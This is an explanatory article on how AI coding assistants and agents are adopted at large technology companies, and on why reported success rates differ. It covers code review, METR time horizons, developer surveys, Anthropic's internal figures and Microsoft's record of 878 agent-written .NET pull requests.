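# AI coding tools in large technology companies: adoption, reported success rates and disputes over engineers' experience

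## How the tools work and what "success" can mean

AI coding assistants suggest, write or change code for a programmer. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. Since the early 2020s, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have made these tools part of ordinary engineering work, as have the companies that build the models. Their engineers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how often the tools produce usable code. They disagree partly because the tools change within months and work better on some tasks than on others. But much of the disagreement seems to come from measurement, since two people who quote a "success rate" may be counting different events at different stages of a code change.

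### How a change gets into the shared code

A large company keeps most of its software in a shared codebase, which engineers don't normally edit directly. An engineer who takes on a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, works on a private copy. The engineer saves the edits as one or more commits and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add those commits to the shared code. Automated tests run the changed program and flag any result that differs from the expected one. Colleagues read the change and ask for corrections. Once they are satisfied, someone merges the pull request, and other engineers then build on the updated code.

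Google has published a detailed account of its code review process. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, with a description, to a review tool that shows how it differs from the existing code. Automated comments appear first. Reviewers then comment, and the author answers or uploads a new snapshot. This may repeat several times. The change needs three kinds of approval. Another engineer has to mark it "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), meaning that the code does what its author says and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase has to agree that the change belongs there. Someone Google has certified in the programming language has to confirm that the style is right. One person often covers all three. The author may commit the change, which users of other systems call merging, only after it has all three approvals.

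In an emergency, though, an author can force a change through and get the review afterwards, according to Google's *Critique*, a description of the review tool. Greiler, in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, contrasts Google's company-wide review rule with Microsoft, which had no such blanket policy.

Google uses code review to catch bugs, but considers it more important for making sure that people other than the author can understand the code and keep it working for years. Reviewers can therefore send back a change that passes every automated test. Scoring an AI tool by tests alone applies an easier standard than the one its code must meet at work.

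After code is merged, it still has to be released to users. Companies often do this in steps, as Meta did when it sped up its own coding assistant. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes sending each improvement to 10% of engineers first, to see whether anything broke, and then to half of them for a week-long comparison. If a fault turns up after the merge, the team can revert the change or repair the fault with another change.

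### From line completion to agents

The first widely used assistants completed lines of code. As the programmer types, the tool shows a guess at the rest of the line in grey, and pressing Tab accepts it. GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, previewed its Copilot in 2021. Meta built an equivalent for its own staff, CodeCompose, and finished rolling it out in the spring of 2023. Next came chatbots, which returned short pieces of code that engineers had described and could paste into their editors. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025.

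Coding agents became everyday products in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with text that may include requests to use tools, for instance to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The harness carries out the requests, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again. An agent asked to add a feature might search the codebase for the relevant files, edit them until the program compiles, and then keep changing the code until the tests pass. It may then open a pull request by itself.

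With line completion, engineers review a few words at a time before the words enter the file, but an agent may give them nothing to review until it has finished a change across a dozen files.

Developers adopted agents quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines in commits, and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted them by February 2026. The method can miss adopters because users can switch some of these traces off. In October 2026 GitHub reported 220 million merged pull requests a month, triple the number less than a year earlier. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who attended the announcement, attributed the rise to agents, and it is hard to think of another cause of that size.

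What the agents can do by late 2026 depends on who sets the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Anthropic cites the results for its own models: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*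 that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's figures for its own research work look much lower. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

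A model can manage 16-hour tasks in METR's tests and still fail at half of the three-hour tasks in an office. Differences that METR itself warns about explain much of this gap. The tasks behind its published horizons are self-contained, and a program can score them, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the particular codebase. METR's human times also come from skilled contractors who have never seen the project, so a "two-hour" task might take an insider much less time. METR also found that agents' scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

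The most striking successes fit this pattern. In 2026 Jarred Sumner had agents rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. According to Willison, the rewrite changed more than a million lines in 11 days, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Bun already had a test suite with a million individual checks that did not depend on the original language, so the agents could find out at every step whether they had broken something. Epoch AI, a research group, has built a benchmark on a similar idea, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), in which models recreate whole programs without access to the original source code. Models have more trouble with tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests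 of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

At the companies furthest along in adopting AI, writing code is no longer the slow step. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks. The company was already using AI to help with review. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced that a team of agents was reading nearly every pull request there. The product version comments on changes but neither approves nor blocks them, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. By October, most changes on the Claude Code team had gone through at least one round of AI review and repair before a human looked at them.

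### What the numbers count

Seven measures turn up again and again in arguments about these tools.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions that programmers keep, out of those they see | Length of each suggestion; later edits and deletions |
| Share of AI-generated code | The part of new code that a company attributes to AI | Whether the code was worth having; human time spent directing and checking |
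| Success rate of pull requests | Merged, divided by merged plus closed without merging | Human repairs before the merge; attempts that never became a pull request |
| Revert rate | The share of merged changes that someone later undoes | Faults that a further change repairs, or that nobody has found yet |
| PRs per engineer | Pull requests per person in a given period | Size and worth of each change; the reviewers' time |
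| Task time | Time to finish a task, with the tool and without | Upkeep afterwards; work nobody would have begun without the tool |
| Self-reported hours saved | Engineers' own estimates | Forgotten checking time; how long the task would really have taken by hand |

Meta's first results with CodeCompose show that two measures of success can give very different figures for the same tool. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16,000 developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions, not counting any shown for less than 750 milliseconds. Accepted suggestions made up 8% of the characters developers entered, excluding large pastes and similar input. The figures differ because an acceptance rate counts a five-character suggestion the same as a fifty-character one and ignores all the code people write while no suggestion is showing.

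The acceptance rate and the share of code supplied by the tool can rank cases differently. Rust developers accepted only 17% of suggestions, compared with 22% for Python developers, yet CodeCompose supplied 9% of the Rust code and 8% of the Python code. There were only 212 Rust users, so this comparison is tentative. Meta later let the tool suggest several lines at once, and Dunay and colleagues found that these longer suggestions made up 16% of those displayed but 42% of the accepted characters. These figures come from small models used in 2023 and 2024 and don't describe current tools, but the difference between the two measures still applies.

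Acceptance rate also doesn't account for the time programmers spend looking at suggestions, including those they reject. Robbes and colleagues cite an observation study in which programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code. They also cite a study of 2,000 Copilot users in which acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive people *felt*.

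The share of AI-generated code depends on which code is counted. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged to Claude. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, since the company's tracking has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the same ambiguity in late 2025, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a prediction of 90% had come true. Relying partly on private conversations with employees, the essay estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines on average across the company, and closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. Its more lasting point is that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a gain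 in speed, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The same questions apply to Google's figure of 75%.

The success rate for pull requests is the share merged out of those either merged or closed, leaving out any still open. If an agent opens 100, and reviewers have merged 60 and closed 20, the success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, though only 60% of the attempts have been merged so far. Microsoft's record of 878 agent-written pull requests in its .NET software is the best-known case of this measure. A merged pull request counts as one success whether it needed one glance or three days of a colleague's corrections. The measure also excludes attempts that an engineer discarded privately or that an AI reviewer sent back before any human saw them. The rate could therefore rise as companies add more automatic checks before human review, even if the agent doesn't change.

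"Success rate" also has unrelated meanings. Anthropic reports that on its most open-ended tasks Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude classifies a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. OpenAI's 46% refers to tasks that agents finish without human help. Comparing these figures with each other or with a merge rate is not very informative.

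Among measures of success, counts of output rise fastest. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, but few people would conclude that the company became twelve times as productive. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical engineer there merged each day rose eightfold, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it, and the company thinks that was somewhat high too.

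Task time, especially in a randomised trial, comes closest to what most people mean by productivity. It has also contradicted self-reports more than any other measure. In the METR trial that Willison summarised in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they had believed the tools were making them faster.

### When a tool saves time

None of these measures shows whether using the tool on a given task was worth it. Simple arithmetic helps answer that question, as the model below illustrates with invented numbers.

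Say a task takes *m* minutes by hand. Prompting the tool and checking its output costs *c* minutes, and the output is good enough with probability *p*. The engineer tries once and, if the result is no good, does the task by hand. The average time is then

*c* + (1 − *p*)*m*

The tool saves time only if this comes to less than *m*, which means that *p* has to be greater than *c*/*m*.

If a tool succeeds half the time on a task that takes an hour by hand, the engineer still spends an average of 30 minutes doing the task by hand after failures, plus the time spent prompting and checking. If prompting and checking take 15 minutes, the average total is 45 minutes and the engineer saves 15. If they take 45 minutes, the average total is 75 and the engineer loses 15. Two engineers with the same success rate can therefore truthfully give opposite accounts of the tool. The first saves time at any success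 rate above 25%, while the second needs more than 75%.

The time a task takes by hand matters just as much. If someone who knows the code well could do the job in 20 minutes, and prompting and checking take 15, the tool must succeed more than 75% of the time to save time on average. A newcomer who would need two hours breaks even at 12.5%. For this reason alone, reports from experts in familiar code should differ from those of people working outside their own field.

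It also matters whose minutes go into *c*. In an essay on what a serious AI product would look like, carried on the page *Programming Isn't Special*, the Python programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who publishes as Glyph, argues that current coding tools push the checking into code review. The nominal author can pass the work to a reviewer without ever looking at it, which Glyph calls a "dark pattern". If the author adds 15 minutes to *c* and the reviewer adds another 30, the task takes 45 minutes of the author's time but 75 minutes of staff time in total.

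Then there are the faults that nobody catches. Suppose that in a fraction *q* of all attempts a flawed change gets through, and that each one later costs *d* minutes to find and repair. The average becomes

*c* + (1 − *p*)*m* + *qd*

and the break-even point rises to (*c* + *qd*)/*m*. In the favourable case above, with 15 minutes of prompting and checking, let a defect cost four hours. At *q* = 5% the average goes from 45 minutes to 57, and the tool still helps a little. At 10% it is 69 and the gain has gone. Hand-written code has defects as well, so only the extra ones should count against the tool, and if the tool's code has fewer the term turns into a saving. The trouble is that *q* and *d* become visible weeks or months later, often to someone other than the engineer who reported the success.

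Maintaining code adds to costs even when nothing is broken. The programmer James Shore, whom Willison quotes, points out that a team that doubles its output of code also doubles its maintenance costs if each piece costs the same to maintain.

Lefkowitz had published a model of the same kind in August 2025. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, adds up the time to write a prompt (*W*), to wait for the answer (*I*) and to check it (*C*), plus the price of the tool converted into working time (*E*), and divides the sum by the chance of a correct answer times the hours a human would need:

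(*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

A tool is worth using if the expected time and money spent with it, divided by what the task would take without it, is below 1. For example, a task might take 45 minutes by hand, while each attempt with the tool takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking, at a negligible price. The ratio is then 0.49 if one in two attempts succeeds, 0.98 if one in four does, and 1.22 if one in five does.

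Unlike the engineer in the first model, Glyph's keeps prompting until the answer is right, which takes 1/*P* tries on average. The break-even point is the same, but the gains and losses are larger. For the hour-long task with a 50% chance of success, persistence cuts the quick-to-check case from 45 minutes to 30 and raises the slow-to-check case from 75 to 90. This assumes that every new try has the same chance of success as the first. Often it won't, since a failed attempt is some evidence that the task is hard for the tool, though the engineer may also learn from it how to write a better prompt.

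Agents have changed some of these terms since 2025. They retry by themselves and work in the background, which means much of the waiting and re-prompting now costs money instead of taking up people's time. Glyph was not much worried about the price term, but one small games company that Willison describes now spends thirty times its payroll on AI use. Glyph's assumption that the first answer is right at most half the time also looks dated for many tasks, if Anthropic's session figures are even roughly right.

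The essay's discussion of how people estimate these quantities from memory has aged best. Losing ten minutes to a useless answer feels like an ordinary annoyance with computers, but a prompt that finishes four hours' work feels like magic. The engineer remembers that success, perhaps without noticing the six hours of failed ten-minute attempts that came before it. Glyph concludes that engineers will intuitively underestimate checking time and overestimate the success rate, and suggests that they set a time limit before writing the first prompt.

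## What surveys say about use and trust, and Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Almost every recent survey finds that most programmers use AI coding tools, and 90% is a common result. In 2025, Google's DORA research programme surveyed about 5,000 technology workers and found that 90% used AI at work. JetBrains (2026), a company that sells programming software, found in January 2026 that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work. That summer, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) also reported 90%, but for developers who used coding agents at least once a week, which is a very different behaviour from using any AI tool.

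### Who answers

The best-known survey is run by Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on attitudes to AI. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. This bias probably matters more now, because people who ask an AI instead have less reason to visit. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they now came less often for simple questions.

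JetBrains seems to have the most careful sample. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, set quotas by region, and weighted the answers so that people familiar with its products would not skew the results.

*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 900 subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. In the invitation, the newsletter promised a longer report to respondents who left an email address, an offer most attractive to people who already like reading about AI tools. The survey found that leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were. This may also affect the results of a survey of nearly 600 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, describes those respondents as leaders,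 so they are often reporting on what other people do.

### From access to daily use

A company may pay for an AI tool that few of its engineers use, and engineers who say they have used AI may have tried a chatbot only a couple of times. The figures below are ordered roughly from access to daily use. The Pragmatic Engineer's results come from a summary on the COR Summit website, and the 2025 figure comes from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

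| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LeadDev, via Kapani, September 2026 | Respondents whose organisation has adopted Claude Code | 78% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Developers who use AI tools at all | 79% |
| The Pragmatic Engineer, via COR Summit, January–February 2026 | Subscribers who use AI tools at least weekly | 95% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Professional developers who use agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
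| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Professional developers who use agents at work daily | 68% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Daily users among those who use coding assistants or agents | 73% |

The 73% in the last row covers only developers who use a coding assistant, so the share of all developers who use AI every day must be lower. JetBrains' 68% is the safer figure for daily use because it covers all the professional developers in the sample. Stack Overflow's results page has a similar problem. It lists 80% of respondents as using AI for an hour or more a day, but the blog post about the same survey appears to give that breakdown for daily users only.

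In LeadDev's survey, 78% of respondents reported adopting Claude Code, and 50% named it as the tool in most active use. Kapani's summary wrongly treats the 50% as daily use. A respondent whose engineers use Claude Code all day but use another tool slightly more would not be counted in it. Organisations in the survey had often adopted several tools; 64% had Claude's chat version and 56% had GitHub Copilot. If everyone who named a tool as the most active had also adopted it, about 64% of Claude Code's adopters put it first, compared with 25% of Copilot's. These figures seem to reflect competition between tools, and they are weak evidence of how many engineers use AI on a given day.

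The tools engineers use vary with company size. In the Pragmatic Engineer survey, according to COR Summit, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees Copilot was more common, at 56%. COR Summit attributes this to procurement cycles and existing contracts with Microsoft. Dan Moore, a director at the software company FusionAuth, says in Kapani's article that when engineers go around the approved tool, managers should ask what was better about the other one. An engineer at a large company who reports that "AI" is disappointing may be describing the particular tool the company bought.

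Use of AI tools has grown, although the survey questions have changed. Stack Overflow's share of developers who use them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Extending this trend to 2026 is risky because Stack Overflow reworded the question and stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession. Tech Brew (2025) reported that only about 31% of developers in the 2025 survey used agents at least once a month. A year later, JetBrains found that 90% used them every week. The samples differ, and people may now call more things agents, but neither is likely to explain most of the increase.

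The 2026 respondents who develop with AI mainly used it to generate code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

### Trust that depends on checking

Developers' opinions of AI tools have not improved as use has grown. Tech Brew reported that the share of Stack Overflow's respondents with a favourable view of the tools fell from 70% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, while the share who distrusted their accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The favourable share recovered slightly to 62% in 2026. It was 71% among daily users, though people who dislike a tool tend not to use it daily if they have a choice.

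On trust, Stack Overflow reported a spectacular reversal: more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% the year before. Most of that jump probably comes from the answer options. In 2025 people placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 the 14,304 who answered chose between statements:

- 48.0% trusted AI when they could easily verify the output
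- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions
- 16.3% trusted it for low-risk work tasks only
- 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions

The rest were unsure or didn't use AI. An engineer who thinks the output is often wrong and reads every line of it could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and then, without changing their opinion, chosen the first statement in 2026 and been counted in the 87%.

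On their own, the 2026 answers are more informative than the old scale. About half of the respondents say their trust depends on how easily they can check the tool's output, which is sensible given the break-even arithmetic in the previous section. Two engineers who trust the same tool equally may therefore use it very differently if one has a fast test suite and the other has to reason through the code by hand.

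### Surveys inside companies

General surveys combine responses from thousands of workplaces. Three academic studies looked more closely at what people gain, and all three found high satisfaction or perceived productivity, but some other measure looked much worse.

In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon who had access to GitHub Copilot how satisfied they were with it and how much time it saved them each week. The survey drew 2,989 responses. Of those counted, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours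 and were neutral or unhappy.

The highest option on the question about time saved was "2+ hours per week", so developers who saved two days gave the same answer as those who saved two hours, and a large gain would not have shown up in the results. Respondents also decided whether the AI questions applied to them, so some people who used AI tools may have skipped those questions.

Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers help explain how people can like a tool that saves so little time. Several valued not having to ask for help, which one described as "poking people individually". They also brought up other things that minutes saved per week don't measure: mental effort, how easy the code was for colleagues to review, and whether they were still building expertise and felt that the work was theirs.

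The second study, *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It is based on a survey that began at a technology company in May 2025 and received 57 responses. Only a quarter of the respondents worked in the company's software division, and 30% worked in finance and operations. Most respondents (88%) said their productivity had improved, and 44 people put the gain at 25% or more, but many kept only 25–50% of the code that the tool generated.

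Those answers can both be true, because someone who can reject bad code at a glance may save time while throwing most of it away. Respondents also used the tools to find packages and understand existing code, which doesn't produce code to keep. The survey had 57 respondents, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The paper's review of 35 earlier surveys may be more useful. Most of those surveys covered ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot over short periods, and Vukovic and colleagues found a "notable absence" of work on agents. Academic surveys of coding tools tend to describe the tools of a year or two earlier.

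In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same software engineers twice, which is less common than a single survey. They recruited them through professional networks and nine organisations, and 95 completed both questionnaires, in October 2024 and April 2025. All were using AI tools, and 41% of the original group lived in New Zealand.

In both rounds, 84% of participants said their productivity had improved since they began using an assistant. Of those who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating both times and nobody moved to a negative rating. Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined, so these answers show stable opinions about whatever each person meant by the word.

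They also asked about three parts of the experience of work: how quickly engineers get feedback, how much mental effort tasks take, and whether they can concentrate without interruption ("flow"). The share who said AI had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%, and disrupted flow was the most common complaint. One participant wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process". Vella and Blincoe call this combination a "productivity-experience paradox".

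The paradox is somewhat weaker than its name suggests. The matched group was so small that the rise from 14% to 27% is about a dozen people. Average ratings for mental effort and flow fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and they stayed on the positive side of neutral. Feedback improved significantly. The shift in engineers' attention from writing code to checking it is better supported. By the second round, 82% of participants spent less time writing code, and the share who ranked maintainability as their main worry had grown from 3% to 19%. The paper's term for the new work of directing, judging and correcting AI output is "supervisory engineering". Both rounds took place before most developers had agents, so the amount of supervision has probably grown since.

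Engineers estimated all of these gains themselves, and developers in randomised trials have felt faster while working more slowly. Managers don't necessarily know better. In LeadDev's survey, only 26% saw a significant boost in productivity. The survey also found that 31% of organisations measured the effect of their AI tools, up from 18% a year earlier, and another 48% were still working out how.

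### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Anthropic is an unusual workplace to study because its engineers use the product they build and can often get help from the people who trained it. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, conducted 53 interviews and examined Claude Code usage data. It published the results that December.

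Respondents said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Second Brain's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* gives the figures for a year earlier as 28% and 20%. Kapani cites a measure that was not self-reported, a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day after the company adopted Claude Code. That figure compares output before and after adoption, without a comparison group of engineers who didn't use the tool.

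Respondents used Claude for most tasks, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. For the rest, they had to steer the tool or check its output. Some worried that the deep technical skills needed to supervise an AI may fade if the AI does most of the programming.

About 27% of the work done with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, which complicates every estimate of the gain. If Claude was involved in 60% of all work, these tasks made up roughly a sixth of everything the respondents did. Some may have been very valuable, but engineers who had never got round to them presumably thought other things mattered more, so it would be wrong to count each one as equal to a task they would have done anyway.

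In the March 2026 staff poll, the median estimate of output with AI was four times the output without it, compared with one and a half times in the 2025 study. The groups and questions differed, but Anthropic had also given its staff much stronger models in the meantime, including Mythos Preview. The State of AI says Anthropic was more cautious about its eightfold increase in merged code than many of the people who repeated the figure. The company also admitted that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

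Anthropic sells Claude, so a study showing that Claude transforms engineering helps its sales. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered another of the company's studies, noted its interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. GitHub has a similar interest in its finding that 88% of Copilot users feel more productive, and so, to some degree, does JetBrains in its own figures, since it also sells AI tools. These interests are a reason to look for the sample, question and counting rule behind each figure, and to trust it more when they are given, though they don't make the figures false.

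### "90% of the code"

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. Six months later, the estimate for Anthropic itself was "70, 80, 90%". Amodei then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Reporters mostly quoted the first answer.

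Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, reviewed these statements in the autumn of 2025. It charitably took the prediction to be about Anthropic alone and still judged it false. It believed that some teams had reached 90% of merged lines but that they were a minority. It expected the prediction to come true after nine to fifteen months instead of three to six. That was a fairly good guess, as Anthropic's own count had passed 80% fourteen months after the prediction.

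Redwood's essay criticized the way Amodei handled the claim more than the prediction itself. Redwood wrote that he had an incentive to suggest that the forecast had been right and that AI was progressing quickly, and that he didn't clearly correct the record. It added that Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, because its plans for avoiding catastrophe depend partly on the public believing what it says about its models. Redwood suggested that the company publish the number in a formal document such as a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, and explain exactly what it had counted.

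Redwood also guessed in the essay that if engineers did get 90% of their merged code from AI, they would be less than twice as productive. A reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of merged code had collapsed, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

The objection doesn't account for how much time engineers spend on work other than writing code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, review, meetings and waiting for tests. If AI did all the writing instantly and perfectly, the same work would take 60% of the time, making the engineer about 1.7 times as productive. The gain would be limited to this even with no fall in quality. Redwood's guess is also consistent with the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff had reported that August. To make engineers four times as productive, AI has to take over much of their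 other work too, and by 2026 agents were doing some of it, including testing and a first round of review.

By then, claims about the share of code written by AI had risen from 90% to 100%. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said that it had written all of his code for more than two months. Similar claims became so common that JetBrains decided to find out how typical they were. In its summer survey, reported in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), it asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the past month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance, or written without AI.

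The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%. They add up to more than 100% because people picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Only around 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. The share was 32% among those who mainly used Claude Code and 42% among those who mainly used OpenAI's Codex, so even in these groups most developers were well short of the laboratories' figures.

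The results varied widely with developers' seniority, location and programming language. About a quarter of senior developers were above the 80% mark, a larger share than among juniors. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers were above it, compared with only about 16% in Europe and the UK. Programmers who worked mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand, while those who used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript left more than half of theirs to agents. An engineer at an AI laboratory who says that agents write all of their code and a C++ programmer in Germany who finds the claim absurd may therefore both be describing their own work accurately.

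## Microsoft: 878 agent-written pull requests in the .NET runtime

Survey figures depend on people's memories and on who replies. Microsoft's .NET team has left better evidence, mostly because it works in public on GitHub, where anyone can look up a proposed change, read the reviewers' comments and see whether they accepted it. .NET is the software needed to run programs written in C# and a few related languages. Its central codebase, dotnet/runtime, has about 14 million lines.

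In May 2025 the .NET team began giving tasks in the runtime repository to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works in the cloud and submits its work as a pull request. Stephen Toub, a leading .NET developer, counted the results after ten months for a report that Microsoft published on 23 March 2026. The agent opens a pull request only when a maintainer asks for one. Maintainers had merged 535 of its 878 pull requests, 253 had closed without a merge, and 90 were still open. Excluding those still open, the success rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's human authors over the same period and 79.7% for outside contributors.

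The 19-point gap between the agent and Microsoft's staff is hard to interpret. Engineers mostly gave the agent small, well-defined tasks and kept those that needed judgment, which should have helped its score. But engineers often drop an idea that doesn't work without telling anyone, while every failed attempt by the agent becomes a public pull request. Toub gives the example of a proposed new way of searching text. The agent wrote several hundred lines to implement it, performance tests showed that it wasn't worth having, and the pull request counted as a failure, though a person might never have opened one.

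Microsoft, Toub's employer, sells the agent through GitHub, so it had an interest in a good result. But Toub also published the failures, and readers can recount the totals.

### One record, several success rates

Counting the 90 open pull requests as attempts lowers the rate from 67.9% to 60.9%. The total also includes 59 pull requests in which the agent changed no code, usually because the engineer had changed their mind or the problem turned out to be fixed already. Of these, 56 had closed by the time of the count, and excluding them raises the 67.9% rate to 73.1%.

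Toub also suggests a more generous count. He had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed pull requests by the reason they were closed. It classified 20 as valuable explorations, 20 as designs the team rejected after discussion, and 6 as fixes for problems that no longer existed. Adding these 46 to the merged pull requests gives what he calls a "value delivery" rate of 73.7%.

A stricter count of the agent's successes may also be justified, because human developers pushed their own commits to 280 of the 535 merged pull requests, or 52%. By comparison, only about 10% of merged pull requests written by people had commits from someone else. The agent's first submission was merged with no further commits after a human had commented in only 158 cases.

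| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | All 878 opened | 60.9% |
| Merged | 788 decided | 67.9% |
| Merged | 732 decided that changed any code | 73.1% |
| Merged, or closed but still useful | 788 decided | 73.7% |
| Merged without human commits | 788 decided | 32.4% |
| Merged as first submitted | 788 decided | about 20% |

Citing this record, one engineer could say that the agent succeeds nearly three times out of four, and another that it gets things right one time in five. The 20% figure is a harsh standard because reviewers routinely ask human authors for changes too. The 32.4% figure is also harsh, because a maintainer may push a small correction just to avoid explaining it.

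Pull requests with human commits had a success rate of 86.2%, compared with 55.1% for those without. Much of that difference probably comes from the maintainers' choice of what to repair rather than from the help itself, since few people would spend time repairing a change they had already decided to reject.

The largest group of closed pull requests, 112 of the 253, were drafts that expired. The repository closes a draft after 30 days without activity, and Toub attributes these closures to the team's backlog management, not the agent. That seems only partly right, because a busy maintainer is more likely to neglect a draft that looks unpromising, so some of the 112 may be unrecorded rejections. The AI model's count of 41 closed pull requests with plainly wrong approaches is better read as a minimum.

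### After the merge

Maintainers later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent pull requests (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Toub calls the samples too small to show a difference. With only three reverts, the agent's true revert rate could plausibly be twice that of the other pull requests.

Some problems never led to a revert. In one case, a colleague reported that two decoding functions gave a false error when their input contained spaces. Toub assigned the report to the agent within minutes. The agent added a missing check and some tests, and the team merged the fix. The colleague then noticed other variations of the same problem and had to open a second pull request. The agent's fix was correct but covered only the reported case, and it is counted in the statistics as a merged pull request without a revert.

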